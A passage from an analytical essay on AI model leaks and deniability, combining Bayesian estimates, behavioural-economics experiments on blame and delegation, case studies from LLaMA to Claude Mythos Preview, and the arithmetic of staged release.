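So loose control can help a company deny that it intended a leak, because it makes leaks far more common, but it also makes it harder for the company to deny all responsibility. An observer who concludes for this reason that the company didn't plan the leak must also accept that it ran a 60% risk of losing the file. The company then tolerated the release if its leaders knew the risk, and was careless if nobody had worked it out.

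Loose control also differs from a cover story in Joseph and Malis's model, where the leader still acts covertly. A company that wants its AI model to get out and has loose control may not need to act secretly. If its researchers are like those at other companies, the chance of a leak is already 60%. Arranging a leak would raise the chance to 90% but might leave evidence. The company might prefer to wait, and then there would be no secret instruction for an investigator to find.

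The calculation so far assumes that wanting a leak does not affect how a company chooses its precautions. But a company that wants a leak has an obvious reason to choose loose control. Suppose 30% of companies that do not want a leak still choose loose control, because it is cheaper or because they want many researchers to use the model. The table shows what happens as companies that want a leak become more likely to choose loose control.

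| Companies wanting a leak that choose loose control | Chance that a leak was wanted, under loose control | Chance that a leak was wanted, under tight control |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 14% | 67% |
| 60% | 25% | 53% |
| 90% | 33% | 22% |

In the top row, loose control is no evidence of what the company wanted, so the results match the first calculation. In the middle row, loose control still lowers suspicion, but by less. In the bottom row, a leak looks more suspicious under loose control than under tight control, because most companies that want a leak have chosen loose control. A cover story fails in this way when the innocent-looking action and the hidden purpose go together too often.

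An investigator should ask why the company chose to control the model loosely. The choice is weak evidence of intent if the company had always shared its models this way, or if its competitors did the same. It is much stronger evidence if the company relaxed its usual precautions for one model, against the advice of its own security staff and shortly before a leak that suited it.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 10%. If only 1% of companies want a leak, the chance that a leak was wanted falls to about 15% under tight control and below 2% under loose control. Nobody has measured the real figure. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a leak and still disagree about whether the company planned it, because one trusted AI companies less to begin with.

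A search for direct evidence can narrow this disagreement. Suppose that, of the 135 leaks under tight control, companies arranged the 90 that they wanted. An investigation that would uncover 90% of such plans would miss 9, and nobody wanted the other 45 leaks. If it finds nothing in a particular case, the probability that the company arranged the leak falls from 67% to 17% (9 of 54). An investigation that would uncover only 10% of plans would miss 81, so finding nothing would lower the probability only to 64%. An innocent company can therefore reduce suspicion much more by letting outsiders examine its access logs and internal messages than by publishing the results of an inquiry that had no access to them.

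The public may also overestimate how thorough an investigation was. Joseph and Malis warn that monitoring can work against people who campaign for accountability. If the public believes that journalists and watchdogs catch most wrongdoing, it will take their silence as a sign that nothing happened.

### Whether distance from an act reduces blame

Bayes' rule describes what people should conclude from the evidence, but it takes experiments to find out whom they actually blame. Economists have run many experiments in which one participant can profit at another's expense without doing so directly. Some measure how people behave when they have an excuse, and others measure how harshly people punish those who use one.

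The best-known study of excuses is *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. Most chose the equal split when they knew these amounts. In another version, participants knew only their own payoffs. Taking the $6 might leave the stranger either $1 or $5, and participants could find out which by clicking a button at no cost. According to *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), 44% chose without looking.

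Dana, Weber and Kuang also tested shared responsibility. Two participants made the choice together, and the stranger received only $1 if both chose the selfish option. Each was much more likely to choose it than a person deciding alone, as Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes. In a third variation, a computer could choose at random if the participant took too long. The stranger could not tell whether the person or the computer had decided, and selfish choices again became more common.

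These results fit a company whose leaders never ask how likely a leak is. They want many researchers to use the model, and an estimate of the risk might oblige them to share it with fewer. Being in a group may make it easier not to ask. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a paper on how people manipulate what they know, notes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it.

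Other researchers have replicated the result about ignorance many times. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that participants were just responding to being watched. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, had avoided the information. The rate varied from 16% to 73% between studies, though, and some experiments, including some in Norway and some involving donations, found no effect. Some participants may have been inattentive or not thought the choice through, rather than deliberately avoiding the information.

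People can also distance themselves from a selfish act by getting somebody else to do it. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. The participants who hired agents could profit without making a selfish division themselves. A manager who rewards staff for getting a model widely used, and never asks how they did it, is in a similar position.

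Deniability would not help a company much if observers still blamed it. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people blame someone who delegates an unfair choice. Participants played in groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 points each to themselves and the second player and only 1 point each to the other two. The first player could also hand this choice to the second player. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose could pay to take points away from others in the group. When the second player had made the unfair choice, the punishment fell mainly on that player rather than on the first. The chance to avoid punishment also gave first players a strong reason to delegate.

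Lucas Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011) describes experiments in which third parties could punish a player for keeping money from a poorer one. They punished less when the transaction went through an intermediary, even one who made no decisions, although using the intermediary left the poorer player with less money. A separate study found that people also gave less credit for charitable donations when an intermediary was more noticeable.

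After a leak, the researcher who posted the file is an obvious person to blame. Bartling and Fischbacher's result suggests that the public will direct much of its anger at the researcher, even if the company made the leak likely by handing out thousands of copies. But the researcher's guilt is no reason to excuse the company, since both may have acted badly.

Ignorance seems to give less protection than delegation. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber in which participants who caused an unfair result after avoiding information about the consequences received less punishment than those who caused it knowingly. But when the result was fair, participants who had avoided the information received more punishment than informed ones. Observers apparently objected to the decision not to look, whatever the result. A company that never assessed the risk of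 a leak might therefore escape the charge of planning one but still face criticism for failing to check.

These experiments differ greatly from a real leak of an AI model. Participants mostly played against strangers for small sums, and the harm was a few dollars or points. Those who could punish usually knew exactly who had decided what, which is often the main dispute after a real leak. They also had to judge on the spot, whereas a regulator or court can spend months questioning witnesses and reading internal messages, and may be less willing to excuse someone for acting through an intermediary. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the first public reaction to a leak than about the outcome of a formal inquiry.

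The research on ignorance points to a practical way to make deniability harder. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, the share of participants who stayed ignorant fell sharply when they had to actively choose whether to see the information, and fell further when they would see it unless they declined. In many companies, executives will learn how likely a leak is only if they ask. If security staff instead had to send them an estimate before any weights went out, an executive who wanted to stay ignorant would have to refuse to read it.

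## Real cases of models getting out

When an AI model gets out unofficially, the public can usually see what got out but must rely on the holder's account of how it happened. The best-documented case is LLaMA, the language model whose weights Meta lost control of in March 2023. Five later cases are useful comparisons because the holders had authorised different things and responded differently.

| Case | What the holder had authorised | What got out | Explanation that fits best |
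|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Copies for approved researchers | Weights | Careless, or tolerated if Meta foresaw the leak |
| Miqu, 2024 | Copies for selected customers | Compressed weights | A leak by a customer's employee, which Mistral then tolerated |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Publication, but only after a safety test | Weights | An open release made by mistake |
| Unnamed test models, 2025 | Hosted access without the developer's name | No weights | Planned |
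| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Storage of customers' own models | Unfinished weights, according to press reports | Theft |
| Mistral's code, 2026 | Nothing | Source code | Theft in May, probable resale in September |

### How LLaMA got out

The case began on 24 February 2023, when Meta announced in a blog post, *Introducing LLaMA*, that it was "publicly releasing" the model in four sizes. But people had to apply for access through a link in the accompanying research paper. Meta would decide individually on applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, a limit Meta said was meant to prevent misuse.

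Meta wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing power to study large models. LLaMA came in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. In standard tests it matched or beat much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. A small, capable model is useful to hobbyists with good graphics cards as well as to university laboratories, so many people who had no chance of approval had a reason to want a copy.

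Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) traced the leak to a user called llamanon, who posted the smallest and largest versions on 4chan on a Thursday, apparently 2 March. CyberScoop dated the post to the Friday. Either way, Meta had kept control of the weights for about a week. The user shared them as a torrent. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file directly to one another, so no single website holds it or can remove it. Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher, compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and confirmed to The Verge that they matched.

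Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The proposal would have put the link beside the one to Meta's application form, and its title presented the torrent as a way to save bandwidth. Almost any GitHub user can propose a change to a public page, and the page's owner decides whether to accept it. The proposal was therefore a joke or a provocation by an outsider, and is not evidence that Meta approved of the leak.

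Meta did not deny that the model had leaked. A spokesperson told Vice (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that Meta still believed its approach balanced responsibility and openness. Meta would not tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they had come from. Its silence is weak evidence of anything, since a company that is still investigating and one with something to hide would both decline to answer.

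The spokesperson's wording suggests that somebody got around the application process, perhaps by lying on the form. An approved researcher could also have passed on a copy in breach of the licence. The difference matters for judging Meta's precautions, because better checks on applicants might have stopped someone who lied but would have done little to stop a genuine researcher who decided everybody should have the model.

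Meta went on sharing LLaMA with approved researchers after the leak, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Anyone who wanted the weights could already get them from the torrent, so closing the programme would have denied honest applicants access and protected almost nothing. The decision to continue is therefore weak evidence that Meta didn't mind losing control.

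### Meta's takedown notices

Meta tried to remove copies from websites. Within days of the leak, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, posted a message from GitHub's staff saying that Meta had asked them to take down a user's LLaMA page as an unauthorised distribution of its property. Delangue warned people against uploading the weights to the internet.

A larger removal followed Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March. In it, the contractor OpSec Online asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl and take action against its owner, and stated under penalty of perjury that it was authorized to act for Meta. OpSec Online alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the project infringed Meta's rights too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects.

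The owner of llama-dl, a programmer who goes by shawwn, had spoken to The Verge two weeks earlier. Asked to confirm that the files had come from 4chan, shawwn (2023) replied, "I downloaded it from Facebook, actually." If that is right, at least one person who helped to spread LLaMA got it from Meta's own servers rather than from the torrent.

These notices count slightly against the idea that Meta wanted the leak. They take little effort to send and could not stop the torrent, so a company that had arranged a leak might send them to keep up appearances. Suppose that 90% of companies that lose a model unwillingly send takedown notices, and that 60% of companies that wanted a leak do the same. An investigator who started with the 14% chance of a wanted leak from the earlier example of loose control would lower it to about 10%. The percentages are invented, but notices would lower the estimate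 much only if companies that wanted a leak rarely sent them.

### Whether Meta should have known

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the US senators who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and called the model's appearance online regrettable but predictable (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023). They wrote that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely and must have realised that people might misuse it, yet appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

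The senators' charges imply different grades of deniable release. Saying that Meta should have known accuses it of carelessness, which can be true even if nobody there ever thought about a leak. If Meta foresaw the leak and went ahead without better precautions, it tolerated the release. The remark about commercial success suggests a motive for wanting the model to spread, though the senators did not accuse Meta of planning it. The charges also partly conflict, because Meta is less likely to have foreseen the leak if it made no serious assessment of the risk.

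A quick leak does not show that the vetting was poor. In the earlier hypothetical, a leak was likely even though almost every researcher was trustworthy. The senators nevertheless relied partly on how quickly the model leaked. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), a press release issued the same day, Senator Hawley's office said that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal" and that the full model was online within days. The senators asked Meta how many people it had approved and how it had chosen them. Without those answers, nobody can say how much difference better vetting would have made.

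The senators' criticism of Meta's decision to hand out copies at all is stronger. They asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through its servers, or in a restricted environment that Meta controlled. Either arrangement would have made a leak of the weights much less likely, but would also have ruled out some of the research. The senators acknowledged that access to a full model allows kinds of testing and collaborative development that are harder with a closed system. Meta could still have given most applicants hosted access and reserved full copies for the few projects that needed them.

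They also complained that Meta had done little to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. ChatGPT refused to write a message that pretended to be from somebody's son and asked for money, but LLaMA would write it. Training LLaMA to refuse such requests would have deterred casual misuse, but it would have given little protection once the weights leaked, because people who have them can train the refusals away.

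Meta may have controlled LLaMA loosely because it had shared models this way before and expected no trouble. Its spokesperson said the company had shared LLaMA in line with its practice for earlier large language models. In May 2022, Meta had indeed offered researchers OPT-175B through a similar application process and under a non-commercial licence. Its loose control of LLaMA is therefore weak evidence that it intended a leak.

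However, Meta's experience with OPT-175B was a poor guide to what would happen with LLaMA. OPT-175B, with 175 billion parameters, was far too large for a home computer, so a stolen copy was useless to most people. Meta designed LLaMA to need less computing power and announced it three months after ChatGPT launched, when far more people wanted a language model of their own. A careful company would have noticed that both changes made a leak more likely.

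Neither the senators nor the journalists who covered the leak in March cited any instruction, internal message or witness to show that anyone at Meta wanted the weights to get out. The case for intent rests on Meta's motive, its weak precautions and the outcome, but these are also consistent with a research team trusting people to obey a licence. Carelessness fits this evidence best. An internal warning from before the release would change the verdict to toleration. The senators tried to find one with their first question, asking what assessments Meta had made of the chance that the model would reach unauthorised people.

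### What followed from the LLaMA leak

Hobbyists and students gained immediately from the leak, while the benefit to Meta is harder to establish. Computing quoted the researcher Stella Biderman as saying that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. Volunteers soon had the smaller versions running on laptops.

Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, thought the LLaMA leak was worse than either keeping the model closed or releasing it openly. He told CyberScoop that LLaMA was still relatively closed to the general public but accessible to "every malicious actor that seeks it out". Law-abiding businesses could not build on the model because its licence forbade commercial use, but fraudsters could ignore the licence.

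The senators gave two examples of what people had already done with LLaMA. Some had used it to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and taken it down after it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca is a poor example of harm from the leak, because Stanford's researchers were the kind of people Meta had intended to approve.

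Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that Meta was trying to exploit an "open access" niche to distinguish itself from its competitors. This commercial motive may explain why Meta gave researchers copies when OpenAI and Google did not. It doesn't explain why Meta would want an anonymous user to post the weights on 4chan, since Meta could have claimed the niche more effectively by publishing them itself.

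Meta released the next version, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, according to its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023). This was about four and a half months after the first version leaked and six weeks after the senators' letter. Businesses could use Llama 2 commercially without paying, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission.

According to Meta's documentation, it trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, so the work had begun before LLaMA leaked. People who defend leaks therefore go too far when they credit the leak for Llama 2, as one Hugging Face user did in 2024 by writing that Llama 2 "wouldn't exist" without it. The leak did show Meta how much volunteers could do with its weights, and may have persuaded it to choose a more generous licence. But Meta could also have reached that decision by watching its competitors, or could have intended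 it from the start.

### Mistral's Miqu

In late January 2024 an anonymous Hugging Face user called miqudev uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b without saying who had made it. The upload contained only compressed versions, which run on cheaper hardware but perform somewhat worse. The model's answers impressed users, who noticed similarities to models from Mistral, a French developer. Some guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantised", since quantising is a way to compress a model.

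They were right about the developer. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers. Mensch added that the leaked copy carried a watermark and that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly".

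Anyone who suspects that Mistral arranged the leak can point to the publicity. For several days people tested a mysterious model and compared it with the best ones on sale, then learned that Mistral already had something better. An anonymous upload was also fairly close to Mistral's normal way of releasing models. In September and December 2023 it had announced official releases by posting torrent links on X with almost no explanation.

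But that habit is also a reason to doubt that the leak was planned. Mistral was willing to publish weights under its own name, so it had little need to do it secretly. A covert leak would also have given away a model related to those Mistral was selling, and made Mistral look unable to control its products to other customers. Mensch's account requires only one careless or excited employee at another company.

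A watermark is a hidden mark that lets the holder recognise its model, and sometimes tell which customer received a particular copy. It can discourage a customer who knows about it from leaking the model and help the holder identify the source of a leak, but it can't prevent copying. If Mistral gave each customer a differently marked copy, Mensch may have had good grounds for blaming a particular customer's employee. But he did not name the customer or explain how the watermark worked, so outsiders had to rely on his word.

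Mistral and Meta also responded differently once their models were public. Meta sent takedown notices. On the page where miqudev had posted Mistral's model, Mensch suggested that the uploader "might consider attribution", but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model.

Some Hugging Face users thought the site should remove Miqu anyway. In a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one argued that leaving it online would set a dangerous precedent and discourage companies from contributing to the site. Another replied that Mistral didn't seem to care, and urged the site's staff to contact the company before taking anything down. Others promised to upload the model again or share it by torrent.

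Those promises make Mistral's restraint harder to interpret. Mensch may have been happy for people to use an old model, or he may have judged that a takedown would annoy Mistral's admirers and achieve nothing. Either way, Mistral knew about the copy and let it stay. The best explanation for the leak is that a customer's employee shared the model without permission. Mensch's remark about distributing it "quite openly" suggests that the earlier precautions were light, although he may have meant to show how little the leak mattered.

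Hobbyists clearly gained, because they had a strong model they could retrain. Mistral gained attention and may have lost some sales of hosted access, but nobody has published measurements of either effect. As with LLaMA, nobody has shown that the company asked for the leak. People who suspected a stunt were relying on how well the leak had turned out.

### Models that developers put out themselves

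Microsoft's release of WizardLM-2 in April 2024 resembles a leak only in its consequences, because the researchers who made the model published it under their own names. They withdrew it because they had missed a toxicity test. They apologised on X, explaining that they had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure, and promised to publish the model again once they had tested it.

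It is unclear who authorised the release. The researchers evidently believed that they could publish, but Microsoft allowed a release only after a test that they had mistakenly not done. A rule that depends only on whether "the company" authorised a release would be hard to apply here. Apparently nothing stopped the researchers from uploading the files before they had completed the test. A technical block on publication until the test result was in would have worked better than a checklist.

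Microsoft could do less about the remaining copies of WizardLM-2 than Meta could about copies of LLaMA. The researchers had published the largest version under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that gives anyone permission, described as irrevocable, to copy, alter and share a work. Many of the people who uploaded WizardLM-2 again could therefore say that Microsoft had allowed them to, which nobody who shared LLaMA could say of Meta. Volunteers gained a free model, while Microsoft got little except embarrassment. The researchers' quick and specific admission fits an honest mistake better than a plan.

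Developers also let the public use models without saying who made them. In April 2025 two models called Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter did not name their developer. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April, OpenRouter revealed that both were early versions of it. That August an image editor called nano-banana became popular on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Google announced on 26 August that nano-banana was its Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

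These tests were "plants", as the term is used for corporate leaks, because leadership authorised them without attaching its name. They are the clearest examples of planned release among these cases. They are easy to reverse, unlike a leak of weights, because users get only hosted access.

A developer has good reasons to hide its name for a while. Users who don't know who made a model can't be swayed by the brand, so their opinions are more useful. If the model does poorly, the developer's reputation doesn't suffer, because it never has to claim the model. Guessing about who made the model also creates free publicity. And the developer sees how people use the model. OpenRouter told users of Quasar Alpha that both it and the developer would record their prompts and the model's answers.

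Withholding the developer's name reduces accountability during the test. A user who receives dangerous advice can complain only to the platform, and can't look up the developer's safety testing. But the platform knows who the developer is, so an investigator with legal powers could find out quickly. In both cases the public learned the name within weeks. It would be harder to hold a developer accountable if it tested a model anonymously, discovered that the model had caused harm, and never came forward.

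### The Fireworks AI and Mistral break-ins

A developer can also lose weights that it has entrusted to another company. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, discovered on 6 October, criminals used stolen internal credentials to reach customer accounts. The second began on 23 October, when attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. They reached those machines the next day and ran unauthorised software on them (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

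Fireworks published an updated notice on 9 November. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Bloomberg's account of the notice in Claims Journal, quotes Fireworks as saying that the early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Secrets are passwords and similar credentials that let programs connect to one another. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, described the models more specifically as unfinished weights.

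The accounts leave some doubt about what happened to those weights. Claims Journal linked the unfinished models to the first break-in, while 杨 listed them among the data exposed in the two break-ins and attributed most of the damage to the second. Greig mentioned stolen datasets and other AI-related data but no models. It is also unclear whether the attackers copied the weights or only had access to them. None of the three reported that anyone had published or sold them. If the attackers copied the weights, they stole them, but the models had not yet become available to the public.

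The attackers had no permission to access the models, which Fireworks was storing with its customers' authorisation. According to 杨, the attackers wanted credentials they could use to resell access to AI models while the victims paid for the computing, so they may not have been looking for weights. Greig cited Google investigators who had seen such schemes run up fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. An unfinished model is worth less than a finished one, but a thief could still gain from the work a customer had put into adapting it.

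Some of Fireworks' precautions seem to have worked. By default, it did not keep customers' requests to models or the models' answers, and Yang reported no evidence that this traffic leaked. After the attacks, Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary access rights, isolated affected systems and moved some training work to a more protected environment. It also told the police and hired outside investigators. Theft is the best explanation, since Fireworks had nothing to gain and much to lose. Whether it was also careless depends on how the criminals obtained the first credentials and why a second attack succeeded less than three weeks after Fireworks discovered the first.

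A holder can sincerely deny that a model has got out and still be wrong, because it has not finished looking. Fireworks' early statements were too optimistic, though there is no sign that it meant to mislead anyone. In its first notice, on 9 October, Fireworks said it had found no indication that account or model data had leaked, according to 杨. A month later it reported that both had been affected. Its reports to one customer, the software company Notion, also became more serious over six days. Notion explained in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that Fireworks first told it, on 2 November, about a small set of data, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached real customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data they had affected.

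Mistral's denial in September 2026 was narrower. On 17 September somebody advertised the company's source code on a criminal forum. Mistral responded that nobody had broken into its systems (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). It had already confirmed an attack in May, which came through a weakness in an outside supplier's software. The attackers claimed to have 5 gigabytes of code and wanted $25,000 for it, while Mistral said the material was not critical (Durand, 2026, *Cyberattaque contre Mistral AI*).

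The denial and the advertisement can both be genuine. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May, so the seller was probably offering old files as new ones. The reports concern source code, not weights, so a buyer would learn something about how Mistral builds its products but would not receive a working model. Mistral's customers still had reason to care when the theft happened. If the files came from May, Mistral may since have fixed the weakness that let the attackers in, whereas a new theft would have meant that somebody could still get in.

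## Staged release and what a leak does to it

Meta meant to limit LLaMA to approved researchers, but the leak ended that limit within about a week. Other developers have planned staged releases, widening access to a model in steps and looking for harm between them. A leak can defeat such a plan, but the extent of the damage depends on whether outsiders get the weights or only hosted access.

### GPT-2 and the origin of the practice

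OpenAI set the pattern for staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It trained the model in four sizes and published the weights one size at a time: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. The nine months gave OpenAI time to study smaller versions before publishing larger ones, and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read.

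During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing the model but saw nobody writing code to do it, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI also published samples of the models' writing so that others could build tools to detect it.

Four outside institutions joined the research. Cornell University, for example, studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. Partners received the model, a secure interface to the larger versions, or both. The standard agreement barred them from passing the model to anyone else and made their liability unlimited, while OpenAI's was small. Solaiman and colleagues recognised that every extra partner made a premature release through hacking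 or a leak more likely.

Even without a leak, other people threatened the schedule by building similar models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version after talking to researchers. Another group published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. By November OpenAI had concluded that withholding the largest version could not stop a motivated person from building their own.

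OpenAI found little evidence that people were misusing GPT-2 and treated this as a reason to publish. The finding doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm, since few people may have wanted to misuse the model. OpenAI also could not see what the most dangerous potential users, such as governments and sophisticated criminals, were doing.

### Solaiman's scale of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release: fully closed systems, which nobody outside the developer can use; staged release; hosted access; API access for other programs; downloadable weights; and fully open systems, which include training data and documentation. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the GPT-2 report, wrote it after moving to Hugging Face. Openness makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control. Gating is a separate choice, because a developer can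 vet people before giving them either a login or a download.

Staged release is a way of moving along this scale rather than a point on it. Stability AI, for instance, first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years, so little of it could have been finished before the leak.

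Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share them within their own circles, and the developer cannot monitor this. She still thinks gating is worth having as a barrier. An applicant who has to find an insider willing to share the model may give up, at least until somebody posts the file publicly.

### What a staged release assumes

A staged release assumes that only the people the developer has chosen can use the model. It also assumes that waiting before the next stage will yield information that could change the developer's decision, and that the developer can still cancel that stage if the news is bad.

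| Assumption | If the weights leak | If only hosted access leaks |
|---|---|---|
| The stage holds | Fails permanently | Fails until the holder shuts the intruders out |
| The wait yields information | Survives in part, without usage records | Survives if the holder keeps records and checks them |
| The holder can cancel the next step | Fails for the leaked model | Survives |

After a model's weights leak, the developer can still learn how people are using it from victims, journalists and researchers. The developer can use their reports in decisions about later models, but it has few decisions left to make about the leaked one.

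Releasing smaller versions of a model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, limits the damage from a leak. If a partner had leaked the 774-million-parameter version in July 2019, it would have become public a month early, and OpenAI could still have withheld the largest version. A developer that gives its first recipients the finished model has nothing left to withhold if one of them leaks it.

### How the number of recipients changes the risk

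As with the 2,000 researchers in the earlier hypothetical, the chance that at least one of *N* independent recipients leaks, when each has a probability *p* of doing so, is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Chance that each recipient leaks | 40 recipients | 200 recipients | 2,000 recipients |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A developer can also use the formula to limit the number of recipients. If it will accept a 5% chance of a leak and *p* is 0.1%, it can give out 51 copies. To give out 2,000 at the same risk, it would need recipients of whom only about one in 39,000 would leak.

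A longer stage gives the developer more information but also more time for the model to leak. Suppose *p* is 0.1% per month rather than for the whole programme. Over nine months, the length of GPT-2's staged release, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of 40 recipients leaked the model.

Real recipients are not independent, so the formula can overestimate the chance of a leak. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether *p* is 0.01% or 0.19% and thinks both equally likely. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak from 2,000 recipients is 58%, not 86%. If *p* is high, a leak is almost certain, and extra leakers barely raise the chance because one is enough. Shared storage has a similar effect. If 50 people at a company use the model from one server, and the main danger is a break-in, the developer should count them as one recipient.

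The formula can also underestimate the risk, because *p* may rise as the programme grows. A developer can interview 40 applicants properly but probably not 2,000, and someone who wants to leak may feel safer among many recipients. If *p* doubles to 0.2%, the chance of a leak from 2,000 recipients reaches 98%.

The formula leaves out the risk from people who are not recipients, such as a contractor's staff. If a contractor's system has a 5% chance of letting somebody in, the chance of a leak from a programme with 40 recipients rises from 4% to about 9%.

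### Claude Mythos Preview

A contractor was the weak point in the best-known staged release of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners and other organisations received hosted access to the model but not its weights. Anthropic said it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model, much as OpenAI had used the smaller versions of GPT-2 to learn about the larger ones.

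The number of recipients depends on whether one counts companies or people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, put the number of companies at 40. The article also reported that David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, thought thousands of people probably had access and said of the unauthorised use that "it was bound to happen". If each company gave 50 people access, the table's column for 2,000 recipients applies, not the one for 40. Lindner was guessing at the number of people, but a developer that counts only the companies it signs agreements with will underestimate its risk.

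A small online group gained access to Mythos through a vendor's system on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that the group had been using it regularly since. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the members said they were curious and proved their access with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's system.

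So the staged release failed to keep outsiders out, but Anthropic still had the only copies of the weights, as far as anyone has reported, and could still decide who received the model next. It is less clear how much Anthropic learned from watching the intruders. A holder can see what people do with a hosted model only if it checks, and the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Lindner inferred that China must have got in too. He offered no evidence, though a system that hobbyists can enter by guessing an address is unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service.

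Shutting intruders out doesn't undo what they have already done. If the model has found a software flaw for someone, the holder cannot take that knowledge back, and a competitor can still train its own model on the answers it has collected. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of training a model on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable.

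Anthropic moved to the next stage in June, adding about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 initial partners. Those initial partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). If *p* is 0.1% for each organisation, growing from 50 to 200 raises the chance of a leak from about 5% to 18%. Anthropic required each newcomer to meet security standards before getting access. Those standards would have to cut *p* to a quarter of its value across the whole programme to offset the larger number of organisations.

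The head start could not last long even without a leak. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the institute as saying that the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, a staged release as long as GPT-2's would still be under way when the public could download a similar model. A leak on the first day would therefore deprive defenders of far more of their head start than a leak in the sixth month.

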